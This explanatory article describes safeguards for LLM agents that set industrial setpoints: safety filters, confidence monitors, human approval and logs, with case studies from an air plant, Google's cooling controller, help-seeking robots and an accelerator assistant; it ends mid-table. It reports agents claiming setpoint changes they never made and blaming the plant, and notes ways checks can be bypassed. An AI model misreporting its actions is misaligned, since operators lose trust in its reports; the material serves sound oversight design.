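# Human approval, safety filters, confidence monitors and event logs for LLM agents that operate industrial equipment

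## How an LLM agent's proposal reaches a machine, and the four safeguards in between

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. These tools can send emails and edit files in an office, or change a reactor's temperature and a pump's speed in a factory. Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, and researchers have been connecting language models to it since about 2023. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 regulated building temperatures about as well as controllers trained by trial and error. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies dry air to a test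 chamber.

Builders of these systems place up to four safeguards between the model's output and the machine: an automatic safety filter, a confidence monitor, human approval and an event log. The protection each one gives depends on where it sits in the plant's control system.

### The control system underneath

In this example, a chemical reactor has to stay at 120 °C. (The reactor and its numbers are invented, except where a source is named.) A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, often a rugged industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with the target temperature, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a valve on the cooling water, carries out the correction. Then the loop repeats. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds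 to minutes for industrial control loops.

The fast loops that hold setpoints make up the regulatory layer. A slower supervisory layer above them chooses the setpoints. For example, it might set the reactor temperature to 124 °C because the feed has changed, while the loop below adjusts the valve. Operators monitor both layers on screens called human-machine interfaces, where they can also change setpoints.

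A plant with serious hazards usually also has a safety instrumented system, typically with its own sensors, logic and final control elements. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, a forced stop that engineers call a trip. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls could not disable it, though some newer products combine the two. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests language models on a simulated chemical plant whose reactor trips at 175 °C, regardless of instructions from the model or anyone else.

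Most designs place the LLM agent in the supervisory layer. Alhazmi's agent may move nine setpoints, including reactor temperature, but it has no command for writing to a valve. The conventional controllers in that plant recompute their outputs every 36 seconds, while the model runs at most once every 15 minutes. The layers are separate because a language model is slow and nobody can show that a fast feedback loop containing one stays stable. One exception is a small laboratory rig on which Vyas and Mercangöz let the model set the power of two heaters directly.

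The Purdue model, a standard map of plant networks, runs from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, places typical LLM use at levels 4 and 5, even further from the equipment. An agent that writes setpoints works much closer to the equipment, at level 2 or 3.

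### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to raise the reactor's setpoint from 120 °C to 124 °C.

Software first collects the equipment's measurements and converts them into text, which the model takes as input. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) uses a digital twin for this step. The twin is a digital model that stays synchronized with the equipment, and it supplies a description of the plant's current state and a set of functions that the agent may call. Omissions from the description can matter a great deal. Alhazmi's first version of such a description listed the ordered product grade and the delivered grade but not the gap between them, and in one scenario the model did nothing while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When the description included the gap, the error fell to 0.2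 percentage points.

The model then produces its proposal, also as text. Ordinary code converts the proposal into a structured command with named fields for the setpoint, value and unit. This step is the format check, and it rejects a proposal that names no known setpoint or gives no usable number. It can also produce a valid command that is wrong. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, consider this translation the most error-prone part of their own design. In their example, the software registers a call to delete a live database as a call to delete the test copy. The equivalent in the plant would be software that files a request for reactor 2 under reactor 1 and checks it against reactor 1's limits.

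Next comes the safety filter. Joo and Kim's version is a good model because it is short and it ran on real equipment. For the reactor, it would ask in order:

1. Is the reactor temperature on the list of setpoints that this agent may change?
2. Does 124 °C lie inside the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does a four-degree move respect the limits on step size, on change per hour and on total change, and has enough time passed since the last move?

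In 14 live runs, 61 commands reached this filter and it blocked 25 of them. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The share of blocked commands is not quite an error rate for the agents, because the experimenters had told them the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so they could learn the limits only by having commands blocked. Eleven of the fifteen forbidden requests were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own notes recommend adjusting together with the permitted one, so knowing a plant well can lead an agent to request changes it isn't allowed to make.

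Some filters also simulate a change before allowing it. Alhazmi's filter simulates the next six hours of plant operation with and without the proposed change. It blocks the change if it would bring the reactor within 3 °C of the trip limit and at least 1 °C closer to that limit than making no change would.

A request can satisfy every limit and still be a mistake. For example, the agent might request 124 °C because it has misread a drifting sensor. A confidence monitor estimates how likely the agent is to be right and, when the estimate is low, stops the request or passes it to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the supporting software built around models, lists low confidence, sensitive data and irreversible operations among the common triggers for halting an agent and asking for help.

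If the design includes human approval, the request now waits for a named operator. The operator sees the old value, the new value and the agent's reason, then accepts, edits or rejects the request.

Software writes 124 to the controller only after that. The regulatory layer then closes the cooling valve a little, which lets the reactor warm up. The software reads the setpoint back to confirm that the controller stored it, but this doesn't confirm that the reactor has reached the new temperature, which takes longer. In Joo and Kim's temperature task, successful runs took about an hour from the first command to reach the target band.

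The readback has to come from the controller, not from the agent's report. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with readback values. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had never made. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robots in *Physical AI*. They count a task as complete when its physical effects are present, and do not accept a plausible description of those effects as completion.

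Last, the system writes a log entry with the time, the inputs, the proposal, the result of each check, the approver (if any), and the value written and read back. Rejected requests belong in the log too, and Joo and Kim's filter records them.

Few real systems contain all of these steps, and they do not agree on the order.

| System | Checks before the command | Role of a person | After a rejection |
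|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim, real air-handling plant | Allowed list, range, recent human changes, change limits | Does not approve single actions | Agent may try again; five rejections in a row end the run |
| Alhazmi, simulated chemical plant | Fixed limits, then a six-hour simulation | None | One revision, then no action |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, general design | Simulation, then a rule check on the result | Possible last resort | Retries up to a set number, then a fallback controller or a person |

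None of the three has a confidence monitor in the sense used here. The Vyas and Mercangöz design begins with a "monitoring agent" that tracks the plant's measurements and requests a proposal when they leave their normal range, but it doesn't estimate whether the proposal is right.

### What each safeguard can do

A safety filter can block a proposed action, and some filters can also substitute a different one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gives a control-engineering definition in which a filter includes a calculation of the safety margin (how far the process is from violating a constraint) and a fallback policy that supplies a safe action when the margin gets too small. The fallback needs as much thought as the check. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, warns that stopping, escalating to a person and switching to a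 backup controller are each safe only under certain conditions. Similarly, keeping the current setpoint is a sensible fallback when a reactor is steady but a poor one when it is overheating.

It also matters which program contains the safety filter. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an LLM agent operates a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers, and the machine's control application enforces the limits. The agent contains no safety logic, so no wording in its instructions can loosen the limits. But the filter covers only the machine and has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can pass every limit and still produce a bad mirror.

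When a confidence monitor escalates, the protection it provides depends on who or what receives the escalation. The recipient may be a conventional controller or a person, and that person may be off duty.

A human approver can refuse a proposal for reasons that nobody wrote into a rule. For this to work, the system has to stop and wait for the approver's decision. On the mirror-coating machine, project policy requires human authorization to change the coating material, but no machine interlock enforces this, so the safeguard depends on people following the policy.

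People often use "human oversight" for something weaker than approval, a person who watches and can step in. Suppose an agent asks to raise a reactor from 120 °C to 124 °C while the operator is on the phone. If the request needs approval, the reactor stays at 120 °C until the call ends. If the operator is only watching, the change goes ahead. Watching takes far less attention, and it may be enough for slow, reversible changes, but it works only if the person notices in time. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can grow before operators know of them. Joo and Kim's third check is a compromise between approval and watching, since the agent holds off when an operator touches the controls. Nobody touched the controls during the 14 live runs, so those runs did not test this check.

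An event log cannot stop an action by itself. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents in general, notes that logging and metrics can only report what happened and raise alerts. Logs are useful afterwards, when somebody needs to find out whether the agent, the filter or the operator made the mistake, or whether the agent did anything at all.

### Guarantees and success rates

Papers about these safeguards make claims that can sound alike but are either guarantees, which must be true if certain named assumptions are true, or success rates, which are counts of what happened in a test.

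Gu and Zhu give a clean example of a guarantee. Their system treats each human approval as a token that an action uses up. If the count of unused tokens starts at zero, then at any later moment

unused approvals = approvals given − actions executed ≥ 0,

so the number of executed actions can never exceed the number of approvals. It makes no difference which model sends the requests, how clever they are, or whether an attacker wrote them. A simple "approved" flag would not give this result, because software can read the same flag twice.

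That is a theorem about a mathematical model. For it to hold in the running system, Gu and Zhu need four assumptions, and they show for each one how safety fails without it. Their own case is an agent that releases software. Translated to the reactor, the assumptions are roughly these:

- The record is correct at the start. It contains no leftover approval that nobody gave.
- Each recorded step matches the real one. "Raise reactor 1" in the record is never "raise reactor 2" in the plant.
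- The list of forbidden states is complete. If the designers forgot that a full vessel is dangerous at 124 °C, the proof has nothing to offer.
- Nothing goes around the system. The agent has no second route to the controller, and an outside event such as a failed cooling pump enters the record before the next decision.

Even with all four safeguards in place, the guarantee does not cover whether 124 °C is a good choice. Gu and Zhu exclude from its scope both harmful values within a permitted action and bad proposals that a person approves.

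Joo and Kim's agents brought the air to its target in 12 of 14 runs. This is an observed result, so it needs no proof or assumptions about the software, but the sample is small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 57% to 98%, and even that treats the runs as independent draws from one situation. Both misses began on weekdays with an unusually warm chamber, and Joo and Kim say neither shows whether the target was reachable. The result is decent evidence that these agents can do this task on this plant, but weak evidence about anything else. The limit on total change in the same plant is closer to a guarantee, because it applies to any model on any day, provided the filter's code is correct and no other path to the controller exists.

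A plant can also trip when its checks work as designed. Alhazmi's models ran 156 simulated episodes, and three ended in a trip even though every move had passed the checks. Each check looked at one move over six hours, but the trips came from the combined effects of several moves, which built up over 10 to 22 hours.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

The case for using more than one safeguard rests on multiplication. The following numbers are invented.

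An agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe. The filter misses 5% of unsafe proposals, so on average 0.5 get past it. A human reviewer misses 20% of unsafe proposals. If the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the filter's, the expected number of unsafe actions that reach the machine is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1,

or one in every 10,000 proposals. Now suppose the reviewer has learned to trust the filter and accepts whatever it passes. The last factor becomes 1 and the result is 0.5, one in every 2,000. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, describes an LLM that can write new setpoints every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At that pace the first figure means an unsafe action about every five weeks and the second means one a week.

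The last factor should be the reviewer's miss rate on the unsafe proposals that the filter has already missed. The reviewer's overall miss rate can be a very poor guide to it. Of 20,000 proposals, 200 would be unsafe. The filter misses 10 of them, and a reviewer who looked at all 200 would miss 40. If those 40 include the filter's 10, the reviewer scores 80% in a test but adds no protection beyond the filter. This can happen even with a diligent reviewer, when the same subtle cases are hard for both to detect or when both rely on the same wrong reading. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

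A working safety instrumented system adds another factor to the multiplication, which is easier to justify here because the system usually has its own sensors. But the system acts only on the thresholds its designers chose, so one set to stop a reactor at 175 °C won't prevent a week of spoiled product at 124 °C.

With the same numbers, if the filter blocks no safe proposals, about 990 of every 1,000 proposals reach the reviewer, and about one in 2,000 of those is unsafe. A 20% miss rate measured in a short test with an attentive reviewer would probably not hold when unsafe proposals are this rare.

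## Data-centre cooling and robots that ask for help: confidence monitors

Two older systems have a confidence monitor, which the three designs compared earlier lack. Google's controller for data-centre cooling discards actions with low confidence ratings and picks from the rest. A 2023 robot system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind stops and asks a person for help when its confidence is low.

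### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a machine-learning system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation before carrying it out. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. This change was requested by the operators, who said they had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

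The controller is not an LLM. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then selects the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- For each possible action, the program estimates its confidence that the action is a good one, and it discards those with low confidence.
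- Chosen actions have to pass two checks. The cloud program compares them with constraints that the operators wrote, and the control system on site then compares them with its own constraints.
- The cloud program and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Software continuously monitors whether AI control is violating a safety constraint.
- If it is, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
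- Each such switch is smooth, so the equipment gets no sudden change.
- Conventional rules take over the cooling whenever AI control ends.
- Operators can override the AI or switch it off at any time.

The confidence check in this design does not involve a person. The controller has billions of possible actions, so it can discard the doubtful ones and still have plenty to choose from, though this probably uses a little more energy. An LLM agent that proposes one setpoint change at a time has no other actions to choose from if that proposal is doubtful.

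With the move to direct control, people also stopped approving individual actions, which would have required up to 288 approvals a day. Operators still set the limits and can step in. The eight safeguards do not include an event log, but the company evidently kept records, since the controller learned from them.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They compare energy use with the period before AI control, not with similar data centres that ran without AI in the same months, so other changes could explain part of the gain. But Google also gave up some savings for safety by deliberately keeping the controller within a narrow operating range. Gamble and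 Gao do not report how often any of the eight safeguards had to intervene, so the figures don't show how well the safeguards worked.

Google's 2016 report that it cut cooling energy by up to 40% is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). The institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies later trained a controller for the chiller plants that cool large commercial buildings, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Energy-Efficient Cooling* describes. Gao co-founded Phaidra, which applies AI to data-centre cooling and whose 2026 products include Prism, an AI assistant for operators and technicians.

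Gamble and Gao do not give the confidence level below which the controller discards an action. If that level is set too low, the monitor lets bad actions through, and if it is set too high, the system discards good actions or asks people needless questions.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to plan a robot's next step and conformal prediction to choose the threshold that determines whether the robot acts or asks for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers.

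Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. The LLM writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The LLM must then pick the right letter, and the software reads the probability it gives each one. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor measure of confidence.

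Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect N calibration cases for which they know the correct option. Each case gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model considered the correct option unlikely. The researchers then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position

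k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is that score. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several or none are left, it asks a person.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, an option needs a probability of at least 0.3 to stay in the set. Say the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to option E. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, only the plastic bowl would stay and the robot would go ahead without asking.

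A probability of 0.55 can be enough to act on because the method doesn't take the model's probabilities at face value. It uses the calibration cases to measure how low the probability of a correct option tends to go. In 90 of the 99 cases here, the correct option had a probability of 0.3 or more.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Assume that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its score is unknown, because nobody has yet said which option is correct, but it is equally likely to land at any rank among the 100 scores. So it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. If it is, the correct option has a probability of at least 0.3 and stays in the set. In general,

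P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

This argument does not require the LLM to be good. A worse model produces larger sets and more questions, but the system still meets the target. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, they found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E. It still planned correctly in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

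In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as a single case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. The guarantee then applies to the whole sequence.

### The robot experiments

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions containing vague phrases such as "a few blocks". Each method had a target of 85% and 200 trials for each type of ambiguity. Conformal prediction stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives.

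The researchers then ran two tasks on real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the LLM knew only in part, and a mobile robot picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen. They compared their method with a simpler one that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned that total so both methods planned equally well, which leaves the number of questions as the main difference.

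| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

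Asking for help nearly doubled the share of completed sorting tasks and raised the share of completed kitchen tasks by half. With conformal prediction, the robots asked fewer questions than with the simpler method for the same quality of planning.

In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, although its plans were right 87% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the text given to the LLM describes the scene correctly. In a plant, a stuck valve would break the first assumption, and a drifting sensor would break the second.

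The number of questions is a more practical problem. The food-sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials. If a controller making 288 decisions a day asked for help with 67% of them, its operators would get 193 questions a day. The researchers made the robot tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a controller in a plant running steadily might ask far fewer questions. Still, Google's operators had already found it too much work to carry out a system's recommendations by hand.

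### What the guarantee leaves out

The rank argument holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. In the experiments, the researchers drew both at random from the same range of situations, so the results confirm that the method works when its main assumption is true but do not test what happens when that assumption is false. A plant changes as equipment wears, feedstock varies and technicians replace sensors, so a threshold set in winter may be wrong by summer.

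Plant readings taken five minutes apart are often nearly identical, so 99 consecutive readings from one quiet shift amount to far fewer than 99 separate cases. Someone also has to label the correct action in each case. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and four hours for the multi-step ones. Kitchen tasks are easy to judge, though, while engineers may disagree about the best setpoint for their reactor.

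Even when the cases do match, the guarantee holds only on average across situations. Imagine 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are routine and 100 come during alarms. If the set contains the correct action for 99% of the routine decisions but only 10% of the alarm decisions, it contains the correct action in 891 + 10 = 901 cases, or 90.1%. The system meets its 90% target even though the correct action is missing from the set in 90 of the 100 alarm decisions. An engineer could calibrate alarms separately, but that requires enough past alarms, and a well-run plant has few.

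The guaranteed success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a plant has only one. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, about one calibration set in 100 would give a true success rate below roughly 82%, according to the formula that Ren and colleagues use. They therefore use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that a randomly drawn calibration set has a 99% probability of meeting the target.

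Last, the person has to answer correctly, which includes noticing when the correct option is missing from the set and stopping the robot. The experiments assumed faithful help, and the sorting task used a simulated person who always liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. If a robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person gets 5% of the answers wrong, the success rate can fall by about three percentage points. Busy reviewers may well get more than 5% wrong.

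### How well LLM agents rate their own work

Ren and colleagues compute confidence from the probabilities inside the model. Many designers simply ask the agent how sure it is, which gives a stated confidence. A monitor can use either kind, but the number has to be informative.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes measures of both the calibration and the discrimination of an agent's confidence reports. Calibration is how well confidence matches results, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always reports 35% is perfectly calibrated, but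 its reports are useless for choosing which actions to stop.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were among the best at the start of 2026 on 100 difficult software repairs. After each repair, a second agent running on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
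|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to fix. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between confidence and results from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of correction doesn't change how the repairs are ranked by confidence, and that ranking was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. The corrected scores would reflect that about a third of the repairs work, but would do little to identify which ones.

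Kaddour and colleagues got somewhat better results by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Under the standard review, 72% of the failed repairs got an estimate of at least 70%, so a monitor that accepted every repair with such an estimate would have let most failures through. The new instruction lowered that share to 45% but raised the cost per repair from $0.23 to $0.52.

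Asking Claude for an estimate during the work was less useful. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. A monitor that called for help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of attempt.

Agreement among several models did not help either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three predicted success too often, a common-cause failure.

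Other measurements in 2026 also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence was above the real success rate for all three methods tested, and attributes this to agents justifying an action once they have committed to it. The paper still describes the numbers as useful for ranking, whereas the results on software repairs were near chance, so how well confidence separates successes from failures probably depends a good deal on the task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that fetch noisy evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident. An agent in a plant also relies on fetched evidence, such as sensor readings and maintenance notes, but the effect may not carry over unchanged.

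### Training an agent to predict failure

Training can improve stated confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks, text adventure games and simulated online shopping. At each step the agent had to give the probability that the whole task would succeed. Training rewarded it with

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

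where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The best policy under this rule is to state the true probability. If the real chance of success is 30%, an agent that states 0.9 earns 0.43 on average, and one that states 0.3 earns 0.79.

In tests on recorded runs, AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 on the household tasks, 0.72 on the games and 0.85 on the shopping. When the agent worked live on household tasks, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. (The untrained figure happens to match that of GPT-5.2-Codex.)

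The step number and the length of the agent's output can explain some of this improvement. A simple predictor that used only those two factors did better than the trained confidence on the household tasks and about as well or better on the games, probably because an attempt that runs long is usually failing. With the two factors removed, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so training had added information beyond them.

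Hathidara also looked at where that information came from and found that the trained agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a plant, a monitor with this weakness might correctly flag every start-up as harder than steady running but miss one in which the agent has picked the wrong temperature.

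The same experiments show that computed confidence can become misleading after training. Before training, a measure based on the model's internal probabilities predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. After training, the measure's AUROC fell to 0.40 on the games and 0.43 on the shopping, which is worse than chance. The model now tended to be more certain at steps that led to failure. Conformal prediction would still meet its target with such a model after a fresh calibration, but the agent would ask many more questions. With the old threshold, there would be no guarantee.

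### How often leading models guess

The agent studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. More recent figures exist for a simpler question, whether a model admits that it does not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

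The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, when it could have declined to answer.

The rate varied widely among leading models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer models scored 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 55% (GPT-6.2 Sol) at maximum effort in November.

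A model can have high accuracy and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answered only 58% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to fewer than 5%.

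These are factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, so a low rate does not show that a model would recognize a bad setpoint. An agent in a plant can also read the current temperature from a sensor instead of recalling it. The closest parallel is an agent that lacks a fact about the equipment, such as a valve's pressure limit, and relies on memory instead.

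The rate can also change with a model's effort level. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 4% at medium effort. A plant that sets a confidence threshold for one model should therefore recalibrate that threshold when changing models, and possibly when changing only the effort level.

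## Particle accelerators: an agent in a working control room

The Advanced Light Source (ALS), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an electron accelerator that produces X-rays for experiments. Its operators can type a request in plain English to the Accelerator Assistant, an LLM agent that finds the right controls, writes a script and runs it on the machine. An operator has to approve all write access to the control system, however confident the model is, whereas the kitchen robots asked a person for help only when their confidence was low.

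The Accelerator Assistant runs on Osprey, an open-source framework that the Berkeley laboratory developed to connect language models to control systems. Other accelerator facilities have since adopted Osprey, including the Advanced Photon Source (APS) at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

### A machine with 230,000 channels

Electrons circulate in the ALS storage ring and give off X-rays, which travel down more than 40 beamlines to experimental stations. The ALS control system, EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), names every value that people or programs can read or set. Engineers call these named values process variables, or channels, and the ALS has more than 230,000 of them. A single magnet can have several, such as one for the current the operator wants and another for the current a sensor measures.

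Mistakes can interrupt the beam. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* that an interruption typically lasts at least 30 minutes, and sometimes several hours. If 40 beamlines are in use, half an hour without beam means 20 lost hours of experiments. A wrong magnet setting can also damage hardware.

The agent is meant for jobs that need a custom script but come up too rarely to have a permanent program. Without it, an expert has to find the right channels, fetch old data and write the script, often under time pressure.

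### From a request to a plan

The software first reduces the conversation to a short description of the task. It then decides separately for each tool, such as archive search or plotting, whether the task needs it. It passes only the relevant tools to the planner, to keep the model's input short as the number of tools grows.

Next, the model writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan lists every step with its inputs and outputs, so before step one runs, an operator can see that step five will move magnets. An agent that decides one step at a time doesn't give this warning. But the model writes the plan before it has searched for channels or read the archive, so a person who approves the plan hasn't seen the values that will reach the magnets.

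Finding the channels is itself hard because the ALS has been accumulating channel names for over 40 years, and many are inconsistent or poorly described. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the search let the model query the database of names directly. It sent many overlapping queries, took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about a dollar per question. Its replacement uses seven fixed tools to search a cleaned-up tree of about 10,000 important channels. Every channel it returns has to exist in that tree, so it cannot invent one, but it can still return the wrong one.

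### From a script to a magnet

The model writes each script in three stages. It describes what the script should do, defines the form of the results, and then writes the code. The developers say this produces more reliable code than a single request would.

Before the script runs, other software checks its text, a step called static analysis. The code examples in Osprey's *Human Approval* include a search for known write commands, such as `caput`, the usual EPICS command for setting a channel. The search finds only commands it has patterns for, so a script that reached the control system by an unusual route could get past it. That is why it also matters where the script runs.

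Scripts normally run in containers, which are software environments isolated from the rest of the computer. Containers are read-only by default, which is enough for analysis and plots. Changing anything on the machine requires write-enabled mode, which an operator must approve at the ALS. Osprey can also store a list of channels the agent may write to, a list of channels it may not, and a permitted range for each channel.

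*Status of Osprey*, a May 2026 conference paper by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, gives the order of these checks: static analysis, the operator's decision, the list of permitted channels and their limits, and finally execution in a container. In the reactor example at the start, the safety filter came before the operator. With Osprey's order, operators may spend time on requests that the software would have refused anyway. But operators can edit a request as well as accept or reject it, and this order applies the limits to their edits too. If an operator typed 300 instead of 30.0 and 300 was out of range, the software would refuse the request.

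Human approval is optional in Osprey, although the front page of its documentation lists mandatory approval for scripts that interact with hardware among the main features. The documentation describes three system-wide modes: one requires approval everywhere, one follows each tool's settings, and one switches all approvals off. An inspector therefore needs to read an installation's configuration file to find out whether it requires human approval.

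Each run saves logs, data files and a Jupyter notebook, which holds code together with its results. With these, somebody can later see which script ran and repeat the analysis. Advanced Light Source's *ALS Accelerator Assistant* also describes an optional, more detailed trace of the channel search, which records every function call with its arguments, result and timing. An investigator would want this trace after a write to the wrong channel, because the saved script would contain the wrong name but not why the search chose it.

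### The magnet-gap experiment

The main demonstration involved insertion devices, which are arrays of magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. Operators can change the gap between the magnets, which affects both the X-rays and the electron beam. A physicist wanted to know whether the beam size at a given gap differs between closing and opening the magnets, an effect called hysteresis.

The request was a short paragraph asking the agent to look up the smallest and largest gap of each device over the past three days, move each device from the largest to the smallest gap and back, and measure the vertical size of the beam along the way. It specified 30 points, a 5-second wait after each move and 5 measurements per point, at 5 per second.

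If the scan uses 30 points in each direction, every device goes through 60 positions and yields 300 measurements. Each position takes about 6 seconds (5 for the wait and 1 for the measurements), so a device needs about 6 minutes plus the time the magnets take to move. The whole sequence takes about an hour.

| Step | What the system does | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Lists all steps before any tool runs | Operator can inspect and change the plan |
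| Channel search | Finds the channels for the gaps and the beam size | Returns only channels that exist |
| Archive search | Fetches three days of gap readings | Reads only |
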